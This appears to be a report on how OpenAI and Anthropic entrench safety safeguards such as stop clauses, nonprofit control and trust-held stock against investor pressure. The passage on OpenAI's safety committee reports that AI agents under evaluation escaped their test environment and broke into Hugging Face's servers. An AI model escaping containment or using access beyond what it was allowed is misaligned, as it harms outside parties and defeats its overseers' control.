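OpenAI is the clearest example so far of investors using their money to press an AI developer to loosen a mission-based constraint. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit everything above the caps. This structure allowed the nonprofit's board to halt a model whatever the cost to investors, although it was not a stop clause.

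### Money that depended on restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert into a for-profit company within two years. Other reports said the investment would instead turn into debt. Either way, OpenAI could have owed billions of dollars that it had already spent.

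On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced a much larger round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank planned to bring in other investors for $10 billion and provide the rest itself. The first $10 billion was due in April and the other $30 billion in December. If OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion. Including the 2024 round, about $26.6 billion depended on the restructuring.

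The deadline probably gave the regulators more leverage too. An attorney general could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion by keeping a lawsuit against it going into 2026, even without winning.

### From the first plan to the final one

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI planned to convert. Her office represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in this case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the nonprofit held charitable assets in his state.

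In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest lawyers. The campaign's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, not to build it. The letter concluded that giving up control over how AGI was developed would violate the nonprofit's duty to its beneficiaries, even if the sale made the nonprofit rich.

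On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain replied a week later that control was not enough, because directors with only a PBC's duty to balance competing interests would not have to put the mission first unless the charter said so, as the subsidiary's operating agreement did. In a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused another group of critics of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

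The campaign got part of what it wanted in the final terms. Bonta signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, when OpenAI completed the recapitalization. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, but on other issues they balance it against stockholders' financial interests.

Investors still got much of what they wanted, including the removal of the caps on their returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. The Foundation lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, which left OpenAI free not to commercialize it, but the new license has no such exclusion. Microsoft gave up its exclusive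 right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

SoftBank completed its investment in December 2025, although the Foundation had kept its power over the board. Ending nonprofit control was evidently not essential to SoftBank, although the first plan had suggested it was. It is less clear whether SoftBank would also have accepted the caps, because OpenAI never made it choose.

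### What the charter protects

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what the company may not do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend Article III of its charter, which contains the mission;
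- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for Class B stock, mainly in acquisitions;
- change the charter or bylaws, "by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These terms block most of the attacks that a new financing round makes possible. OpenAI can sell any amount of ordinary stock without reducing the Foundation's power to appoint the board. The list may have one gap, because only its last item, as California quotes it, mentions mergers in general. A merger that rewrote Article III without changing the Class N rights might therefore raise the problem from the Trade Desk case. The risk seems small, because directors chosen by the Foundation would have to approve the merger.

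The power to remove directors is weaker than the official summaries suggest. Not For Private Gain reports that the charter also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although holders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes removal with its 26%, holders of about 90% of the other shares must agree. If new stock reduces the Foundation's stake to 20%, about 83% is enough. Investors could therefore punish a director for being too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

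### Where each safeguard sits

The safeguards differ in how firmly they are entrenched. Some are in the charter, and changing them requires the consents below as well as the usual votes. Others are in contracts, a board resolution or a published statement.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What else a change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's right to appoint directors | Charter | Foundation's written approval, and 21 days' notice to California before it gives that approval |
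| The company's mission | Charter, Article III | The same |
| Rule that directors consider only the mission on safety | Charter, Article III | Foundation's written approval |
| Safety committee's right to approve safety decisions | Contract between the Foundation and the company | California must promptly receive the contract and any material amendment |
| Safety committee's power to halt releases | Resolution of the nonprofit's board, September 2024, confirmed in both states' terms | Advance notice to California of any material change |
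| Promise to stop competing with a safer project | "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles | No vote, but both states made the document a condition |

OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. This requirement probably covers changes to the rule on safety decisions, which California's 21-day notice requirement does not expressly mention. Deleting any of these safeguards could violate OpenAI's agreement with California, which neither party can end without the other's written consent.

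The closest thing OpenAI has to a stop clause is the power of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power is not in the charter. The Foundation's board granted it by resolution and could presumably narrow it the same way, after telling California. The contract that makes the committee's approval binding on the company is not public.

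The "OpenAI Charter" in the last row of the table contains OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Despite its name, it is not the certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain called the states' insistence on the Charter an important concession, but noted that the promise would have to be in the certificate to legally bind the company.

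### Whether the committee uses its power

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would stand up to the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the nonprofit board's failed attempt to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Some better evidence came in May 2026, when the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested two delays of model releases and had caused others by asking for more data. He said the company had not pushed back.

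A more serious test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible. In June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone had told the committee.

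The incident shows a limit in the safeguard's wording. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the strongest measure named in its terms is halting a *release*, and these models were still in testing. The committee could arguably order a halt to training as a "mitigation measure", whereas the specimen stop clause covers training explicitly. OpenAI did pause some training and evaluation of its next model, Astra, in August, after a preliminary finding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

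The committee also seems to have few resources. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs staff to help them oversee the company. When Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) appeared, OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

The boards of the Foundation and the company were nearly identical at the time of the restructuring. California required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI met this condition by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Those nine could propose weakening a safeguard as directors of the company and then approve the change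 as directors of the Foundation.

The Foundation has a large financial incentive to be lenient. Its stock and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant in particular rewards speed, since it pays nothing unless the shares rise tenfold in time.

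### The planned public offering

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for an IPO. The company had not decided on the timing, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. OpenAI does not appear to have released a public version of the statement by early December. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter between the restructuring and September 2026. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract would survive an IPO. The Class N stock is common stock, so the usual conversion of preferred stock into common stock at an IPO would not remove it, but a new charter would have to repeat its terms to preserve them.

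*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, who expects pressure to build at that point. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. He added that "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

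Fried's concern is nearly the opposite of Weissman's. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that people who can override investors and answer to nobody may do too much, harming both the investors and their own mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and then gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling indefinitely. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors were unlikely to do "anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades, under people not yet chosen. An investor who agrees will pay less for OpenAI's shares, which gives the company a reason to ask for changes even if the Foundation never blocks anything.

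Not For Private Gain argues that public enforcement makes the terms durable, because OpenAI cannot dilute them without risking a lawsuit from the states. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Fried and Reiter partly agree, writing that OpenAI cannot easily discard its structure because Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit.

Both views could be right, because the states can hold OpenAI to its promises and can also release it from them. Changing the California agreement would presumably take only the signatures of the state and OpenAI, and nothing in it requires the state to consult the public first. Bonta and Jennings have already accepted the loss of the profit caps, and voters may replace them with people who care less about AI safety. For now, though, loosening the terms would be awkward. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general began investigating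 OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), and the Hugging Face incident followed a month later.

### A public official compared with a class of stock

Investors cannot weaken an attorney general's oversight through share dilution, stock conversion or a shareholder vote. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must also reimburse the state for experts who review major changes.

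A veto holder only has to withhold consent, but Bonta's successor would have 21 days to study a proposed change and would then have to persuade a court to block it, probably by arguing that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties or the agreement. A judge might hesitate to second-guess directors who said the company needed the money to continue its safety research.

California's agreement also reflects the state's interest in keeping a large employer. Much of the preamble is about jobs, hiring and tax revenue, and the 21-day notice covers moving OpenAI's headquarters out of the state as well as changing its mission. Unlike a trustee with a single narrow duty, an attorney general could trade one of these aims for another.

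At OpenAI, the Class N stock and state oversight depend on each other. The stock makes any weakening of the mission a decision by a charity, and the attorneys general can review the charity's decisions. They would have little to supervise without the stock, but if they had no power of review, the same nine people could both propose a weakening of the mission and approve it.

Few other developers could copy this arrangement. The states obtained their conditions because OpenAI was moving charitable assets and needed the states not to object. A company that had never been a nonprofit could give its veto stock to a charity, but the state would have no opportunity to demand specific promises. The founders would have to write those into the charter themselves.

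## Anthropic: the trust's stock from 2023 to the 2026 share offering

Anthropic's charter protects the right of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to elect most of the board through Class T stock. It does not protect a stop clause, so the directors the trust elects could halt the training of a dangerous model, but Class T does not oblige them to. The stock is still the best evidence of how well an entrenched right holds up at an AI developer that keeps raising money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Its public offering and a concurrent private sale raised about $117 billion more the next month, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

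### How the Class T stock began

In 2021, before the stock existed, Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the investment documents for its Series A financing round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to rework the design with outside lawyers.

At the close of its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which it gave only to the Trust. This limited investors' control, but in return Series C and later investors got the right to fill a new board seat.

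Class T stock let the Trust elect and remove a growing number of directors as the company reached time and fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The stock also came with what the company called "protective provisions", which require Anthropic to notify the Trust of certain major actions but not to get its consent.

The Trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's, so its trustees must strike the same broad balance as a PBC's directors. If Anthropic adopted a stop clause, that purpose would not require the trustees to defend it.

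### The votes needed to change the Trust's powers

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from Delaware in 2024 and published them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

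To change the charter's terms on Class T, or the rule protecting those terms, Anthropic needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. It also needed stockholder approval, either from each of three groups voting separately or in a single vote of all voting stock. Most of the thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the last step in the Trust's phase-in.

| Whose votes count | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
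|---|---|---|
| *Separate groups:* founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| *Or together:* all voting stock | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The combined vote excluded nonvoting preferred stock and any Class T votes, so the trustees could not use their own stock to block it, and strategic investors with nonvoting stock could not vote that stock for either side.

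The 85% figure overstates how safe the Trust was, because the route through separate groups could require far fewer votes. Suppose the founders hold 20% of the votes, Series A holders 5%, other preferred holders 60% and employees 15%. From November 2025, this route requires three-quarters of the founders' votes, half of the Series A votes and three-quarters of the other preferred votes. That is 15 + 2.5 + 45, or 62.5% of all votes, with none needed from employees. Under the earlier thresholds, the three groups could have approved a change with less than 43% of all votes, although the DGCL would still have required a majority of the outstanding stock.

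Anyone who wanted to protect the Trust had to block both routes. The founders in this example could do this alone because they hold more than 15% of all votes and every vote in their own group. An investor with 16% of all votes, all in later preferred stock, could also do it, because those votes would make up almost 27% of the third group.

Stein-Perlman considered the thresholds that applied until November 2025 "pretty low" and could not judge the later ones without knowing who owned which stock. The requirement for 75% of the board was probably the stronger protection. Anthropic's board then had five seats, so four directors had to agree. Once the Trust could elect three of the five, any change needed the support of at least two of those three, and the trustees could remove a director who seemed likely to give in.

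### Whether stockholders can act without the trustees

That board requirement is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told the public about a "failsafe" against the trustees, because a failsafe is of little use if it depends on directors whom the trustees can dismiss. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, also described a stockholder supermajority as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. Stein-Perlman had quoted them in an earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

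Two other charter provisions together seemed to prevent stockholders from ever taking away the Trust's powers without its consent. As Stein-Perlman read them, Class T stock exists forever unless the Trust chooses to convert it, and Anthropic cannot take away the holder's powers while the stock exists. Stein-Perlman wrote that this "seems crazy", suspected a misunderstanding, and set the point aside.

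Two years later loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, came to much the same conclusion in *Anthropic's corporate structure* about a newer version of the charter, filed in September 2026. In that version, loops found no provision for other stockholders to override the Trust. Class T could become ordinary common stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. Any override, loops inferred, must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

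Delaware law supports this inference. The right to elect a majority of directors is a special right, so Class T would get a separate class vote on any amendment that removed that right, and a charter cannot eliminate that vote. Stockholders therefore could not remove Class T's powers without the Trust's approval, even with 85% of the votes and the support of the whole board.

Anthropic could also have written a valid override into the charter by giving Class T the right to elect directors only until a stated supermajority of other stockholders voted to end it. Such a vote would not amend the charter, so Class T would have no vote on it. No such term has been found.

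An override in the trust agreement avoids the class vote because it changes how the Trust acts without changing the stock's rights. The agreement might let a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees, or order them to approve a conversion of the stock. The Trust would then give the consent that the charter requires, but it would have no choice. This reading is probably right, and under it Anthropic's description and the charter could both be accurate. Changing the charter would then require meeting the thresholds that Stein-Perlman found as well as getting the Trust's consent.

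Fried and Reiter, the law professors who compared AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, also think the override exists. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the Trust. This leaves open which investors count and how large the supermajority must be, which determine how much the Trust's powers matter.

Stockholders may also be able to pressure the trustees in court. According to Morley and colleagues, groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement if they have owned a sufficient percentage of Anthropic's equity for long enough. This description refers to equity, not votes, so Amazon and Google might qualify if the agreement counts nonvoting stock, even though they cannot vote in ordinary elections. They could then sue trustees who they believed had sacrificed too much profit for safety.

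A second unpublished contract could matter. As loops pointed out, the September charter seems to treat the Trust as a party to a voting agreement, which might require it to choose directors in a certain way. Voting agreements based on the NVCA's model end when a company goes public. If Anthropic's did too, any such duty ended in November 2026.

### A majority on paper

The Trust was slow to use its powers. It was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, but Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a software executive, until May 2024. By February 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, according to Zinner. It filled the fourth in April by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

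Kreps resigned in May, and the Trust had still not replaced him by early October. By loops's count, the Trust had elected three of the six remaining directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, who represented the preferred stockholders. Under the charter at the time, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months these three could outvote the Trust's directors on most matters.

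This required no amendment. The strength of a right to elect directors depends on the holder's readiness to use it, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for the offering, reflects this. It states that Class T directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of the seats but not necessarily of the directors in office.

The Trust itself had vacancies too. It has places for five trustees and had four when Anthropic went public. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained. The others, as listed by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, were:

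- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. All trustees serve one-year terms that are renewable without limit, so the Trust's outlook could change considerably within a few years, or hardly at all.

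### The founders' share

Anthropic's co-founders had little voting power going into the offering. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In September, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of stock for the seven co-founders, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

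The company set the price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day, according to the investor guide *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
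| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The Class F share has a fixed percentage of the vote, like the founders' stock at Palantir, so Anthropic can sell any number of Class A shares without reducing it. Lichtenberg calculated that the founders would keep their voting power even after selling or giving away 98% of their other stock, and each has pledged to give away 80%. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reported that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

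Class F decides most general votes by itself. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A that they generally would not affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". There are two exceptions. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes. Class F ends if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days. Four founders can decide how to vote the share while all seven remain in that company, and two could do so if only three were left.

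### What survived the offering

The Trust kept its main power, which is to elect four of the seven directors, and Lichtenberg reported that Class T has no expiry date. In September, Anthropic had merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, which did not change its votes because the Trust had owned all of them. Anthropic's stock sales over the years did not reduce the Trust's influence either, because Class T elects its directors separately from other shareholders.

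Zinner noted that under the new arrangement, the Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If the trustees and whoever gives that approval disagreed, the seat could stay empty, and the board could again split three to three. If the new charter also kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, a single refusal would deprive the Trust of its majority.

Investors lost the most, because the preferred stockholders had previously elected a director of their own. After the offering, the general vote fills all three seats that the Trust does not control. The Class F share has a majority of that vote, so the founders can choose the director whom investors used to choose. At OpenAI, by contrast, investors used a change of structure to remove limits on their returns.

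Many of Anthropic's largest investors have no general vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, before counting extra shares that the banks could sell. Google and six chip and computing companies also took part in the private sale of $26 billion of Class N stock. Class N shares generally turn into Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote.

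### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the offering changed who can override the Trust as well as who elects the board. The 2024 thresholds gave investors a large part in any change to Class T, but under the new arrangement the founders and employees would decide.

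The known facts about Class E fit this claim. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would receive a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) described it as voting on "specified protections". The co-founders cannot own any, which makes sense if the stock is meant to provide a second consent that they do not control. The Trust's right to elect most of the board seems the protection most likely to need that consent.

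But none of this establishes the exact votes now needed to amend or end Class T, which still have to be confirmed from the text of the new charter and the trust agreement. The employees' approval could require a bare majority of Class E or a much larger share, and Class A might have to approve too. Perhaps the founders and employees can overrule the Trust only on certain questions, such as the choice of a particular director.

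The 2024 rule cannot have carried over unchanged. One of its routes counted Series A and other preferred stock, and none of the five classes is preferred. The other required 85% of all votes, a threshold that would have a very different effect if Class F counted toward it. The founders would start with 50.1 percentage points and need only another 34.9 from Class A, which is about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. The seven founders hold about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company and a larger part of the Class A stock.

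If Mowshowitz is right, the employees' independence is very important, because they would be deciding whether to take power from a body that can dismiss most of their company's directors. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in 2023, and most sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety, but many own stock that would lose value if the Trust's directors halted a profitable model.

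### Who could remove a stop clause

If Anthropic adopted a stop clause now, a majority of the board would have to propose it and a majority of the votes would have to approve it. The Class F share alone carries enough votes for approval. Unless the new charter requires more than the statutory majority for ordinary amendments, the same people could delete the clause the same way. The Trust would have no vote as a stockholder, because Class T does not vote on general matters.

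| Protection for the clause | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| None beyond the statute | Founders, with a majority of directors |
| 85% of the general vote | Founders and holders of about 70% of Class A votes, with a majority of directors |
| 75% of all seven directors | Founders, with six directors |
| Consent of Class T | Founders and the Trust, with a majority of directors, unless someone can override the Trust |

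In every case the founders have to agree, as long as Class F exists and most of them vote the same way. This protects well against outside investors but not against the founders themselves. Even without special protection, the founders could not act alone if all the board seats were full, because the directors they elect have three of seven votes. At least one of the Trust's directors would also have to support the proposal.

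A vacancy would weaken this protection. If one of the Trust's seats were empty and the chief executive could still break ties, the founders' three directors could propose deleting the clause over the objections of the other three, and the deletion could then pass on the Class F vote. The trustees could prevent this by filling the seat in time. They might argue that the chief executive had a conflict of interest, but owning stock that would gain value from the deletion might not be enough to establish one, since most directors probably own some.

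Requiring 75% of all directors to approve removal of the stop clause would protect it better. Six of seven would have to agree, so any two of the Trust's four directors could block removal even if the founders and public investors all wanted it. A Class T veto would be stronger still. But if founders and employees can end Class T or change its powers, they could remove the veto first and then the stop clause. Anthropic would have to exempt the veto from that override, or it would add only a requirement that employees consent.

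Adding a veto after the IPO might also raise a problem under Nasdaq's rule against restricting public stockholders' votes. Anthropic could reply that Class A holders have little voting power to lose, since the founders already outvote them. That seems a good argument, but it is weaker when the founders are divided, because Class A holders then decide the vote.

Those divided votes are the public investors' best chance of removing a stop clause. Suppose the board proposes deletion and the founders cannot agree. Holders of 70% of the Class A votes take part, and 60% of them favor deletion. Their votes amount to 42% of Class A, which would not be a majority of the outstanding votes if Class A were the only stock. But if the Class F share is voted in the same proportions as the votes cast, it adds 60% of its own 50.1 percentage points. Deletion then passes with about 51% of all votes, because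 a rule meant to settle disagreements among the founders has made up for the investors who did not vote.

Investors without votes can still apply financial pressure. Rijo reported that Google can tie funding to revenue targets, which a company that obeyed a stop clause might miss. According to Zinner, about $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after the private sale. Zinner also noted that having such rights does not mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company could probably resist such pressure for now. It owed about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from the end of September 2026, and the offering alone raised considerably more. Its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so it may need these suppliers' help again.

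The founders' control will last only until Class F ends. Class A holders will then have all the general votes, including votes on deleting a stop clause and on electing the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. The Trust's four directors would then be the main obstacle to removing an otherwise unprotected clause, and investors would need to persuade only one of them.

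## Whether investors should be able to override the veto

A company that gives someone a veto over changes to its stop clause can make the veto absolute, so that the clause stays until the holder agrees to change it. Alternatively, it can include an investor override, which lets a large enough vote of stockholders remove the veto without the holder's consent. Anthropic says its stockholders can override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though it has not published the terms. OpenAI's investors cannot override the OpenAI Foundation.

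A clause protected by an absolute veto can still be amended if the veto holder consents. This matters because a Delaware court would probably not allow a clause that could never be amended.

### The argument that guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter make the fullest case for an override. They study "mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a social purpose. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and employees own stock. Fried and Reiter agree this can happen, but they worry at least as much about guardians who do too much. A company can reward managers for profit but has no comparable way to reward guardians for benefiting humanity. If nobody can dismiss the guardians either, they may hurt investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call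 "double trouble".

An override, which the paper calls a "kill switch", would work mostly as a threat. Fried told Gioino that guardians "don't want to be thrown out" and would probably back off if investors strongly objected to their plans. The evidence for this argument comes from two companies, an ice cream maker and an AI developer.

### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2026

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission and integrity to a largely independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only those nine could remove one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the directors, Unilever kept a Vermont factory open in 2008 after they objected to closing it.

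In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided not to renew the license of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the West Bank. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion of market value. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving it the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

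Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in 2022 and settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, but by 2024 the two sides were back in court over whether it had honored the settlement. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

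The directors' cost to Unilever's investors is hard to estimate. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the boycott announcement, and rising commodity prices had hurt its profit forecast. Its chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but Reuters, which Fried and Reiter cite, linked this to a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The damage to the directors' own aims is clearer, although the settlement got them some money for causes they supported.

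The same story can support nearly the opposite lesson. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that this kind of two-tier structure leaves a social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company. Unilever had no formal override, yet it sold the disputed business, and its successor rewrote the rules on who could serve as an independent director. The independent directors could make a public commitment but could not stop the owner from undoing it. A stop clause is vulnerable in the same way if the company can transfer its models to someone else, so the specimen Class M terms restrict such transfers.

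### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which had warned its investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him as a director, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the decision only minutes beforehand. Press reports attributed the decision at least partly to concern that Altman was commercializing products too fast, though personal conflicts may also have mattered.

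Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When an OpenAI executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman. Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday, and all but one of the directors who had opposed him soon left the board.

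Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble too. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and afterward Altman was still in charge, while several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI plausibly became less safe as a result, but this is hard to establish because nobody knows what it would have done if the board had never acted.

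A formal override would have done little to change how the crisis ended, since investors and employees forced the board to retreat within five days without one. It might have prevented the crisis if the directors had known that investors could lawfully remove them. But they went ahead despite the obvious risk that employees would leave, so it is uncertain how much the threat of removal would have deterred them.

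### What three companies can establish

By Fried and Reiter's count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which had no investor override, had public breakdowns, while Anthropic, which has one, has not. This is very weak statistical evidence that an override helps. If two of the three were bound to fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that the survivor would be the one with an override would still be one in three.

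Anthropic's structure has also had less time to break down. Ben & Jerry's board lasted 21 years before its public breakdown, and OpenAI's for-profit structure lasted more than four. Anthropic's Trust has existed for about three and a half years, and its directors first made up a majority of the board in April 2026, according to a company announcement quoted by Kingston, a business ethics professor. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Anthropic's youth, its people or the Trust's limited powers might explain its record, but they are still confident that the override makes a breakdown much less likely.

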